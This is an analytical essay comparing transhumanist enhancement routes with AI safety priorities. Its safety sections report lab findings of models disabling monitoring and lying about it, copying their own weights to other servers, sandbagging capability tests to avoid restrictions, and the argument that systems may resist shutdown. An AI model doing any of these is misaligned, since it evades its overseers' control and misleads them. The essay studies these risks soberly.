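Better data would help, up to a point. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that the single-letter DNA differences on which such scores rely could explain at least a third of the variance in intelligence. He estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 points, close to what the formula gives. The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos, as the table shows, and few couples have even twenty. Some embryos also fail to implant, so parents cannot count on having a child from their first choice. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not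 drastic)" effects over fifty years.

Embryo selection doesn't fit the stepwise argument very well, because it doesn't raise anyone's capacities. Parents choose which child to have, and that child never had a lower IQ. An adult who wants to become posthuman could benefit only indirectly, if selection gave her more intelligent children and they invented something that helped her.

### Iterated selection and gene editing

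Much larger gains would need many generations of selection, which iterated embryo selection would carry out in a laboratory. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, fertilize the eggs, select among the new embryos and start again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 130 points, according to an essay in Slate.

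The 130 points is an upper limit. Gains should shrink with each round, because each uses up some of the genetic variation that the next would need. The predictor was also trained on living people, nearly all of them within 45 points of the average. An extra 130 points is almost nine standard deviations. Nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants would keep adding up so far beyond any human who has ever lived, and no existing test could measure the result.

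The cell biology isn't ready either. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown entirely from stem cells, but as of late 2025 nobody had reported making a working human egg or sperm that way. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg and induced the egg to discard half of that nucleus's chromosomes. They made 82 such eggs and fertilized them. About 9 per cent grew for five or six days, when a clinic would normally implant an embryo, and all of these had the wrong chromosomes.

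Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person carries the change in every cell and can pass it on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Britain and many other countries forbid implanting an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used its spending bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium. At least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, set out to develop the technique the same year.

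The usual editing tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair it. Zuccaro, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that human embryos often failed to repair the cut and lost part or all of the chromosome instead. Newer editors that change one letter of DNA without cutting both strands should be safer. But there is no obvious place to edit for intelligence. Lee and Wedow's team found 1,271 variants associated with years of schooling, and the typical one was associated with less than two extra weeks at school. Most of them probably just sit near the variants that cause the difference. Anyone editing for intelligence would have to find those causal variants and then make hundreds of changes in one embryo without a serious mistake.

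Doctors can also edit the genes of people who are already alive. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease, using a gene editor they had built in about six months for his particular mutation. This comes closer to a transhumanist upgrade because it changed an existing person, though it only repaired a fault. The treatment targeted his liver, where the fatty particles that carry the editor naturally collect. Editing billions of neurons is much harder. Many of the variants that affect intelligence also probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult might do very little.

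### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface can be given to an adult, and she could have it removed if she disliked it. Nearly all human trials so far have tested devices that read from the brain. Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads carrying electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls the hands and arms. When a paralysed man tries to move his hand, neurons in that part of the cortex still fire. Software learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements and moves a cursor to match.

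Neuralink gave its first patient an implant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiasts' site's dossier compiled from the company's own publications, counts 21 participants two years later. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from a research centre attached to a London hospital, provides outside confirmation of some of these cases, recording seven operations there between October and December 2025. By November 2026 the total had passed thirty, and the company announced that the FDA had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results a company can use to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the device remains experimental and that the company didn't say how many people would take part.

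Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. Choosing correctly among 1,024 squares on a screen conveys 10 bits, so someone who did this once a second without mistakes would reach 10 bits per second. In 2017 a Stanford team reported 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three patients with an earlier, wired device. The figures appear in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* (2024), which also reports Musk's prediction of beating the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. The latest figure is 11.32 bits per second, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). That is about three times the 2017 record after nine years, if the tests are comparable. Chip.pl warns that they may not be, because laboratories use different tasks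 and count differently, and the new figure comes from Neuralink itself.

Neuralink says a healthy person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Some of its users therefore match that speed, and the best may be slightly faster.

Producing words is harder. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in which two participants tried to move their paralysed fingers as if typing. One typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong, and the other was slower. An earlier implant in a speech area of the brain had reached 78 words a minute, but a quarter of the words were wrong. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute from people who imagine moving ten fingers, each standing for a letter. In October 2026 it demonstrated a speech prototype at 75 words a minute. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge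 forma* (2026) points out that no scientific journal or regulator has checked that figure. According to Génération-NT's *Déjà 21 patients équipés, Neuralink passe à la vitesse supérieure !*, the company's target is 140, which is about the speed of ordinary conversation.

So on present figures a healthy person who wanted to communicate faster would do better to talk, but the comparison is different for the people in these trials. In June 2026 surgeons in Michigan implanted the first long-term device from another company, Paradromics, in a 68-year-old woman whose speech most people could no longer understand. She has since used its synthetic voice to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts Into Words* adds that the device works when she only imagines speaking. The company plans to enrol ten patients.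 Paradromics (2026) says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities", though the trial tests only restoration.

Musk promised in October 2026 that output would vastly exceed the fastest human speech within a few years. He hopes faster links will help people keep up with AI. Imagined speech gives the idea some support, since it isn't limited by how fast people can move their mouths. But people may not have much more to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister used activities from typing to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded to estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. If they are right, the bottleneck is mostly in the brain, and even a device that read a person's intentions perfectly would help her express her ideas but not have better ones.

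An interface that made somebody cleverer would probably have to write to the brain as well. The closest attempt so far is a small study by Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018). They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, and recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering. They then stimulated the same neurons in similar patterns, and the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. The result is encouraging, but many people with this kind of epilepsy already have poor memories, so it doesn't show that stimulation would improve a healthy memory. Neuralink is planning a visual implant that would write to the brains of blind people. The company expects the first images to look like Atari graphics, and says the device might one day outperform natural eyes.

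Surgery would also need a much better safety record before it made sense for healthy people. After Neuralink's first operation, some of the threads pulled out of the patient's brain, and only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes kept working. In the second patient, about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes gave signals. The company then changed its procedure and says that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants and that it has recorded no serious harm from the device. A longer-term worry is that the immune system attacks implants and surrounds them with scar tissue. The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Advances Help Reconnect the Mind and Body* reports that Ian Burkhart, an American who received an implant in 2013, asked to have it removed in 2021. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the safety evidence for all the main designs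 and does not call any of them generally safe. The patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and long-term follow-up was incomplete.

Keeping an implant useful also takes work, because the signals drift from day to day. Neuralink's participants spent an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software. The company has now trained the software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, and some users need only about ten minutes a week. One person could use a decoder that was twenty months old. These improvements make daily life with an implant much easier, but they don't make anybody more intelligent than they were before they fell ill.

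### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain altogether. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how engineers might do it. They would preserve a brain, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron through the images and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Programmers would give every neuron and synapse equations for how it behaves, connect the whole model to a real or simulated body, and run it. The slicing destroys the original brain, which raises the question of whether the person would survive.

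Brain emulation has got furthest with the fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned that connectome into a simple computer model in which every neuron follows the same equations. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. Tests on live flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming.

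It's surprising that a model this crude works at all, and its success suggests that wiring explains a good deal. But the model doesn't learn, has no hormones, and stays inactive until somebody stimulates it. In March 2026 an American company, Eon Systems, released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed and fed under the control of a similar brain model. The simulated body had its own software for coordinating the legs, so it's hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

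The most detailed map of a mammal's brain covers one cubic millimetre. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), a group of American laboratories, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched video clips. They then sliced that piece of cortex and mapped more than 200,000 cells and roughly 523 million synapses, so they can compare many of the neurons' activity with their connections. The images of the mouse tissue took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one at the same level of detail would produce nearly two million petabytes. People would also have to check the software's tracing of the neurons, because it still wrongly joins some branches and breaks others.

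Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reassessed the field in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. They divided the remaining work into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models that combine the two and run in a body. Mapping has advanced quickly, but good recordings are scarce. Microscopes can film nearly all the neurons in a young zebrafish's tiny, transparent brain, but in people the best electrodes follow at most a few thousand cells at once.

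Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. A wiring map, or connectome, is not enough to build one because it shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they affect each other, such as how strong each synapse is, how it changes with experience, and how chemicals that drift through the tissue alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells. Researchers can estimate some of this from a synapse's size and shape. They don't yet know how much of the rest an emulation would need to preserve a person's memories and character.

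Computing power may turn out to be the easiest part of simulating a human brain, though a simulation would be useless without data to run. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as a network of simply modelled neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which the fastest supercomputers now exceed. If the electrical behaviour inside each neuron also matters, their estimate rises about ten-thousandfold, to 10²².

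### Upgrades that work alone but fail together

The second claim in premise 1 is that each upgrade works together with the earlier ones. In *Growing Up is Hard* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect this, because the parts of the brain evolved to work with one another as they are now. Changing one part therefore changes the conditions to which all the others are adapted.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely friendly, have little fear of strangers and often speak well, but may never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in attributing this to an imbalance between brain areas. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are of normal size, so signals from the frontal lobes have too much influence. Someone who noticed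 that humans have larger frontal lobes than chimpanzees might try to enlarge them further and could upset the same balance. Other explanations are possible. For example, these children may practise the things they can do and become good at them. Yudkowsky's second example doesn't depend on Deacon. A slight imbalance in the chemicals that carry signals between neurons can apparently turn an ordinary student into someone who thinks everyone around him is part of a conspiracy.

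The risk also accumulates with repeated upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of doing no serious damage, and the risks are independent, the chance that 100 upgrades all go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each upgrade to be about 99.9 per cent safe.

This still assumes that the upgrades don't interact, which Yudkowsky doubts. One hundred upgrades form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of clashing badly, the chance of no clash would be 0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Doctors might test every upgrade separately on thousands of people and never see any of those clashes.

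Real risks needn't behave like this. Brains can adapt, and people with cochlear implants, which send crude electrical signals to the hearing nerve, gradually learn to understand speech. A failure also matters less if it can be undone. Suppose doctors caught and reversed nine out of ten failures. An upgrade that was 99 per cent safe would then carry a one in a thousand risk of permanent harm, and someone could take a hundred of them with about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent harm. Yudkowsky would reply that some kinds of madness take years to appear, and that a person whose judgement had changed might see nothing to reverse. That seems right about upgrades to the mind, though a bad knee replacement is easier to notice. He still thinks becoming much smarter is a good goal, but he has little patience with people who talk as if it were a simple adjustment.

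Yudkowsky had considered these difficulties at the age of seventeen. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), he warned about simple enhancements and named the warning after the mouse in *Flowers for Algernon*, whose great intelligence doesn't last. He was then looking for ways around the law, and he planned to put wires into the emotional centres of children's brains. He guessed that each emotion used particular mental abilities, and that constant stimulation would make the brain devote more neurons to them. Other abilities would lose neurons, and he admitted there was basically no way to predict which. He asked readers to test the method on chimpanzees first.

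The plan was alarming, but the accompanying list of loopholes was sensible. He wrote that people could get around the law, but not by accident. Evolution produces a change only if each small step towards it is beneficial, whereas an engineer can design a package of changes that would each do harm alone but compensate for one another together. Some disadvantages are also tolerable, and what is good for our genes is often not good for us.

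Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) turned similar thoughts into a method in *The Wisdom of Nature*. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why we haven't already evolved it if it would be so good. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce but is much less of a problem when food is plentiful, and Caesarean sections have loosened the birth canal's limit on the size of a baby's head. What we want may also differ from what evolution selects for, as it does with contraception. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, such as a radio link to a computer. If none of these answers fits, we should suspect a hidden drawback. For example, if a drug strengthens memory by raising the level of a brain chemical, someone taking it should ask why the brain doesn't already make more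 of that chemical, and whether remembering more trivia would be a nuisance.

This is a useful test for a single upgrade, and it explains why some routes look safer than others. Choosing among a couple's embryos stays within the range of combinations that nature produces, so the parts of the brain should fit together about as well as they usually do. Ten rounds of iterated selection would go far beyond that range. Devices that only read signals leave the parts mostly as they were, apart from damage by the electrodes. The test is less help for later upgrades. Natural selection never acted on brains that already had fifty modifications, so even if upgrade fifty-one passes the test, that is no reason to think it will work with the other fifty.

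In his reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a way around the mismatch. If every part of the brain ran faster by the same factor, signals between the parts would still arrive at the same relative times. Hanson thought this should obviously work, and that adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion probably would too. A biological brain can't be sped up like this because its chemistry sets the pace, but an emulation could run as fast as the computer allowed. At a thousand times normal speed, a person would live through almost three years of thought in a day. The outside world would seem to have nearly stopped, so she would need a simulated body and surroundings that ran at her speed, and probably the company of other fast minds.

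More speed is a gain in power. An engineer with three years to solve a problem that everyone else must solve by tomorrow has an enormous advantage. But speed alone doesn't make a mind better, and Vinge doubted that a dog who thought very fast for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. A fast emulation would still have to modify her own mind to understand things that no human can. She could at least save a copy of herself before each change and go back to it if something went wrong. But every version she tested would also be a person, and some of them would go mad.

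## What AI safety researchers want first

The mainstream position in AI safety is that developers must learn to control and align powerful AI systems before anyone uses them to remake humanity. A powerful system that went wrong could harm everyone, including people who never wanted it built, whereas a botched brain upgrade harms only the volunteer. This position is about the order of steps, so people can hold it whether they hope to live for a thousand years or find that hope absurd.

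### The argument for loss of control

The argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
2. Power is useful for most goals.
3. A capable enough system could gain power and keep it from people who tried to take it back.
4. Nobody could undo some of the results.

Therefore developers should solve control and alignment before they build a system that capable, and well before anyone asks it to redesign human beings.

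Step 1 depends on how developers make these systems. Rather than writing the goals in line by line, they train a network, using software that adjusts the strength of its internal connections until its outputs score well on some measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Sometimes the measure only approximates what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In other cases, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. More skill would have taken the agent there faster without correcting its goal. The young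 Yudkowsky overlooked this possibility when he assumed that a cleverer machine would be a better one.

As an example of step 2, one company might build a machine to prove theorems and another might build one to sell garden furniture. Both would do better with more money and computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine could therefore resist being switched off in order to finish its work, without fearing death or wanting to dominate anyone.

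However, a system may not seek power even if power would be useful to it. Its goal might take only a few hours to achieve, or training might have given it a strong habit of deferring to people. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's propensity to undermine control from its ability to do so. The argument is weakest here, and much of the disagreement is about how often training will produce systems that plan far ahead for goals of their own.

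Step 3 requires a system to have many abilities, such as carrying out plans over long periods, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself. It also depends on what people let the system do. A program that can rent computers and spend money has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Step 4 explains why safety researchers put so much weight on doing things in the right order. Aircraft makers study crashes to build safer aircraft, and most engineering has improved in a similar way. That method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to try again. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

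Some experts think that loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Small disagreements about each step can produce this wide split. Suppose three things must happen: someone builds a capable enough system, it uses its abilities against human control, and it does so in a setting where it can succeed. If you give each a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, but it falls to less than 3 per cent if you give each 30 per cent.

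### The 2026 safety report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the field's closest thing to an official assessment. Governments asked for it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

The report covers eight risks. Four involve malicious use: criminal content such as scams and faked intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions, namely unreliable systems and loss of control. The last two, disruption to jobs and damage to human autonomy, would result from widespread use. Human enhancement is not one of the eight, and neither the table of contents nor the executive summary mentions it.

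The report leaves this out because it deals only with risks from the most capable general-purpose AI, not because it rejects transhumanism. Its informal reviewers included Anders Sandberg, who defended morphological freedom as a right. Still, the omission shows that a person can work on most of what the field now calls AI safety without having any opinion on becoming posthuman. The chapter on autonomy comes closest to the subject, and it covers the risk that people will lose abilities they already have. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. This suggests that using a tool people can put down may leave them less capable without it. A transhumanist might reply that a better tool should become part of the clinician.

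The report's best evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to new servers. In both cases, the AI systems went beyond what their operators would have wanted. But the settings were artificial, and telling a model to achieve a goal "at all costs" comes close to inviting such behavior.

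In some experiments that are harder to dismiss, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. We would expect this from Step 2, since a system that keeps its freedom to act can do more towards most goals. These lower scores also make the danger harder to measure. Models increasingly produce text that identifies a test as a test, so good behaviour during tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

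Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they assessed could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. But they relied on evidence published before December 2025, and by their account the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would grow about thirty-five-fold in three years, so agents' failures at longer tasks are reassuring only for a short time. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, Bengio calls the gap between the pace of progress and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

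The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Researchers who accept the four steps conclude that alignment must come first, but they still have to explain what should come second.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a task for a superintelligence. He thought that choosing a good task was a real problem, but that the hardest problem was designing an AI that wouldn't automatically wipe out the human species. For example, an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He compared arguing about the ideal task too early to planning the victory party before anyone had a chance of winning the revolution.

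Yudkowsky's proposal starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred chose A, but in an obvious sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. A superintelligence would work out the volition of everyone alive by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

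Such predictions can go wrong, so Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures of how far to trust them. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the present person. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would not understand his own extrapolated wishes.

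All three do much more to weaken the case for doing something than the case for preventing something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem for a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

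Nothing here forbids people from upgrading themselves. The wish to become better is part of a person's volition, and Fred, Yudkowsky's example, hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy". If the rules worked as Yudkowsky intended, the AI would need very broad agreement to steer humanity towards a particular posthuman form, but much less to block a change that people would predictably regret. If humanity's choice about upgrading were still unsettled, the AI would keep the options open and wait.

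Unlike a vote, the agreement would take into account how strongly and clearly people felt, as well as how many of them there were. A firm wish shared by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference shared by 60 per cent. More troublingly, the agreement would be among predicted versions of people, so a woman who objected to what the AI did would learn only that a wiser version of herself had approved. Yudkowsky saw this danger between humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence. It might well predict better than a politician, but predicting that Fred would consent is not the same as getting his consent.

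*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will die out. If upbringing alone can change people's interests this much, wiser versions of us might care about things that mean nothing to us, or might never agree. Yudkowsky's rules about distance partly answer this, since they give the versions least like us a strong veto and little power to command. But the proposal still relies on imaginary upgraded people to judge for real ones, so the worry that upgrades change what people value applies here too.

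According to Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the proposal is also meant for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI on complicated targets, and is not something to try first.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, proposes that people do the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the passage. Humanity would first reach existential security, meaning that its long-term potential was safe. It could then take its time to consider which possible future would be best, a period Ord calls the Long Reflection.

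*Quotes about the long reflection* includes a definition in which the reflection lasts thousands of years and comes before immensely important, irreversible decisions, such as whether to spread to the stars. People might think "with the aid of improved cognitive ability" during this period, so some upgrading could happen before it ended. On this reading, a memory drug that people could stop taking would be allowed early, while replacing all biological humans with uploads would have to wait. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord wants to protect humanity so that it can "grow into something even more amazing", which could include becoming posthuman.

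Since living people would do the reflecting, they could give real consent. They would still need a way to settle disagreements, and everyone would have to hold back in the meantime, because one group that went ahead could decide for everyone else. Without longer lives, nobody alive today would see the reflection finished.

Stocker objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity may be unable to reach security without making some of the choices it wants to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government, and whether to create one is a question the reflection should settle. He also counts altering the human genome among these momentous decisions. The problem seems worse for AI, since making a superintelligence permanently safe may involve fixing some of its goals before people have finished deciding what they should be.

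I think a defender can reasonably ask, at most, that people choose the route to safety that closes off the fewest futures. An AI that prevented catastrophes and accepted correction would close off fewer than one with a complete theory of the good. This principle is weaker than postponing every irreversible choice, but people could actually follow it.

### Hopes and doubts about enhancement

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the question of enhancement to arrive much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI might compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade. People might live much longer and become able to raise human intelligence or "radically modify human biology". He hopes these changes will be good if people make them responsibly, but he discusses them in a section on what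 could go wrong even after the other risks of AI are under control. He warns that attempts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or hungry for power. Uploads might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, but they carry risks he finds "disquieting".

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Its remedies for the problems of enhancement are thin, though. Amodei offers five responses to job losses, but for enhancement he mainly hopes that people will use AI to foresee and prevent the problems. That would work only if the AI were already trustworthy, so he too puts alignment before enhancement. But he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because others would build it anyway and democracies needed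 to stay ahead of authoritarian states. MIRI has much the same fear but wants development to stop. Amodei's argument about competitors is serious, though he also runs one of the companies that would have to stop.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of transhumanism, thinks alignment is mostly a means to posthuman ends. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, only because they want to become the heirs themselves. Torres cites Amodei's remarks on uploads, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued for merging with machines and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitized if he dies too soon. Torres is right that wanting aligned AI and wanting to become posthuman fit together easily, as Yudkowsky's career shows. But Amodei's remarks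 come from a passage about risks, and Torres added the claim that transcendence is Amodei's ultimate goal.

Other people who fear AI want no posthuman future at all. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, groups AI with genetic engineering and "brain-tampering" as technologies whose worst excesses we should stop. Hoel thinks the most neglected long-term goal is keeping humanity human, and complains that many who study the far future overlook it. He could agree with Yudkowsky about controlling AI in the near term but disagree about nearly everything that should follow.

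These essays show that people with incompatible hopes support work on alignment, including some who would first make humans smarter so that they could solve it. There are too few essays to show how common each attitude is among researchers. The table gives typical positions, and people who have belonged to both movements, such as Bostrom, may accept entries from both columns.

| | Transhumanism | AI safety |
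|---|---|---|
| Main source of danger | Ageing, death and the present limits of body and mind | Powerful AI with unintended goals, or in the wrong hands |
| What to preserve | Each person's life and freedom to change | Humanity's survival and its power to choose its future |
| Order of steps | Each upgrade when it is safe enough for the person who wants it | Control and alignment first, irreversible changes to humanity later |
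| Attitude to delay | Costly, because people die waiting | Often worth the cost, though researchers disagree about whether a long pause is possible |

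## Merging with AI to avoid being left behind

Putting alignment first makes sense only if people can stay in charge of a machine much cleverer than they are. Some well-known technologists doubt that people can, and want them to join with AI instead, which they call "the merge". They think that if human minds and AI became so closely connected that they were no longer separate, neither could leave the other behind.

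### The case for one team

Sam Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* argues that merging with AI is probably humanity's best-case scenario. Altman thinks that somebody will build superhuman AI unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thinks a merge could avoid this by creating "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". In the alternative he describes, humans become a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

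In Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk says that when Homo sapiens became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and that AI might do the same to us. He wants Neuralink to cure diseases first, but his long-term aim for the company is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Axios's *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) quotes him as ultimately wanting "to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI". He later shortened the company's mission statement to "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", which Business Insider used as the title of an article.

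Musk thinks the main obstacle is that people communicate so slowly. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he told an interviewer in September 2026 that people reach about 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange trillions. He said that talking to us would be like talking to a tree for such a machine, and concluded that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines. A longer report of the interview, 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), adds that he admits present implants fall far short of the speed he wants. Even if an implant made someone a thousand times faster than his figure for the human maximum, a computer sending a trillion bits per second would still be ten million times faster.

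Ray Kurzweil regards AI as an extension of ourselves, so he does not expect a second species. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny devices will connect the outer layers of our brains to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes people will inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic headset can control. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he said at an event. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that the headset on display there was a mock-up that didn't work.

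### Loose and strict merging

Altman wrote that a merge could mean plugging electrodes into our brains or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". People merge with AI in a loose sense when they rely on it for much of their thinking, and in a strict sense when a device connects AI to the brain or a computer runs the mind itself. *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, uses the strict sense when it describes the patient as having AI fused into his brain. That is an exaggeration, since his implant only lets him control a cursor.

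The loose merge is well under way. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile essay from 2026, cites a study in which more than half of teenagers used AI for schoolwork. The essayist also asked a class of 350 university students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used chatbots to produce an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. (They may all have been thinking of the same few people.)

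Altman already thought in 2017 that the merge had begun, citing as evidence that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when" and that he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms himself. By 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. His examples show that people increasingly depend on machines, but not that this makes anyone safer. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot is still separate from it, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. The argument for safety requires a merge in the strict sense, but nearly all the evidence that the merge has begun is about the loose sense.

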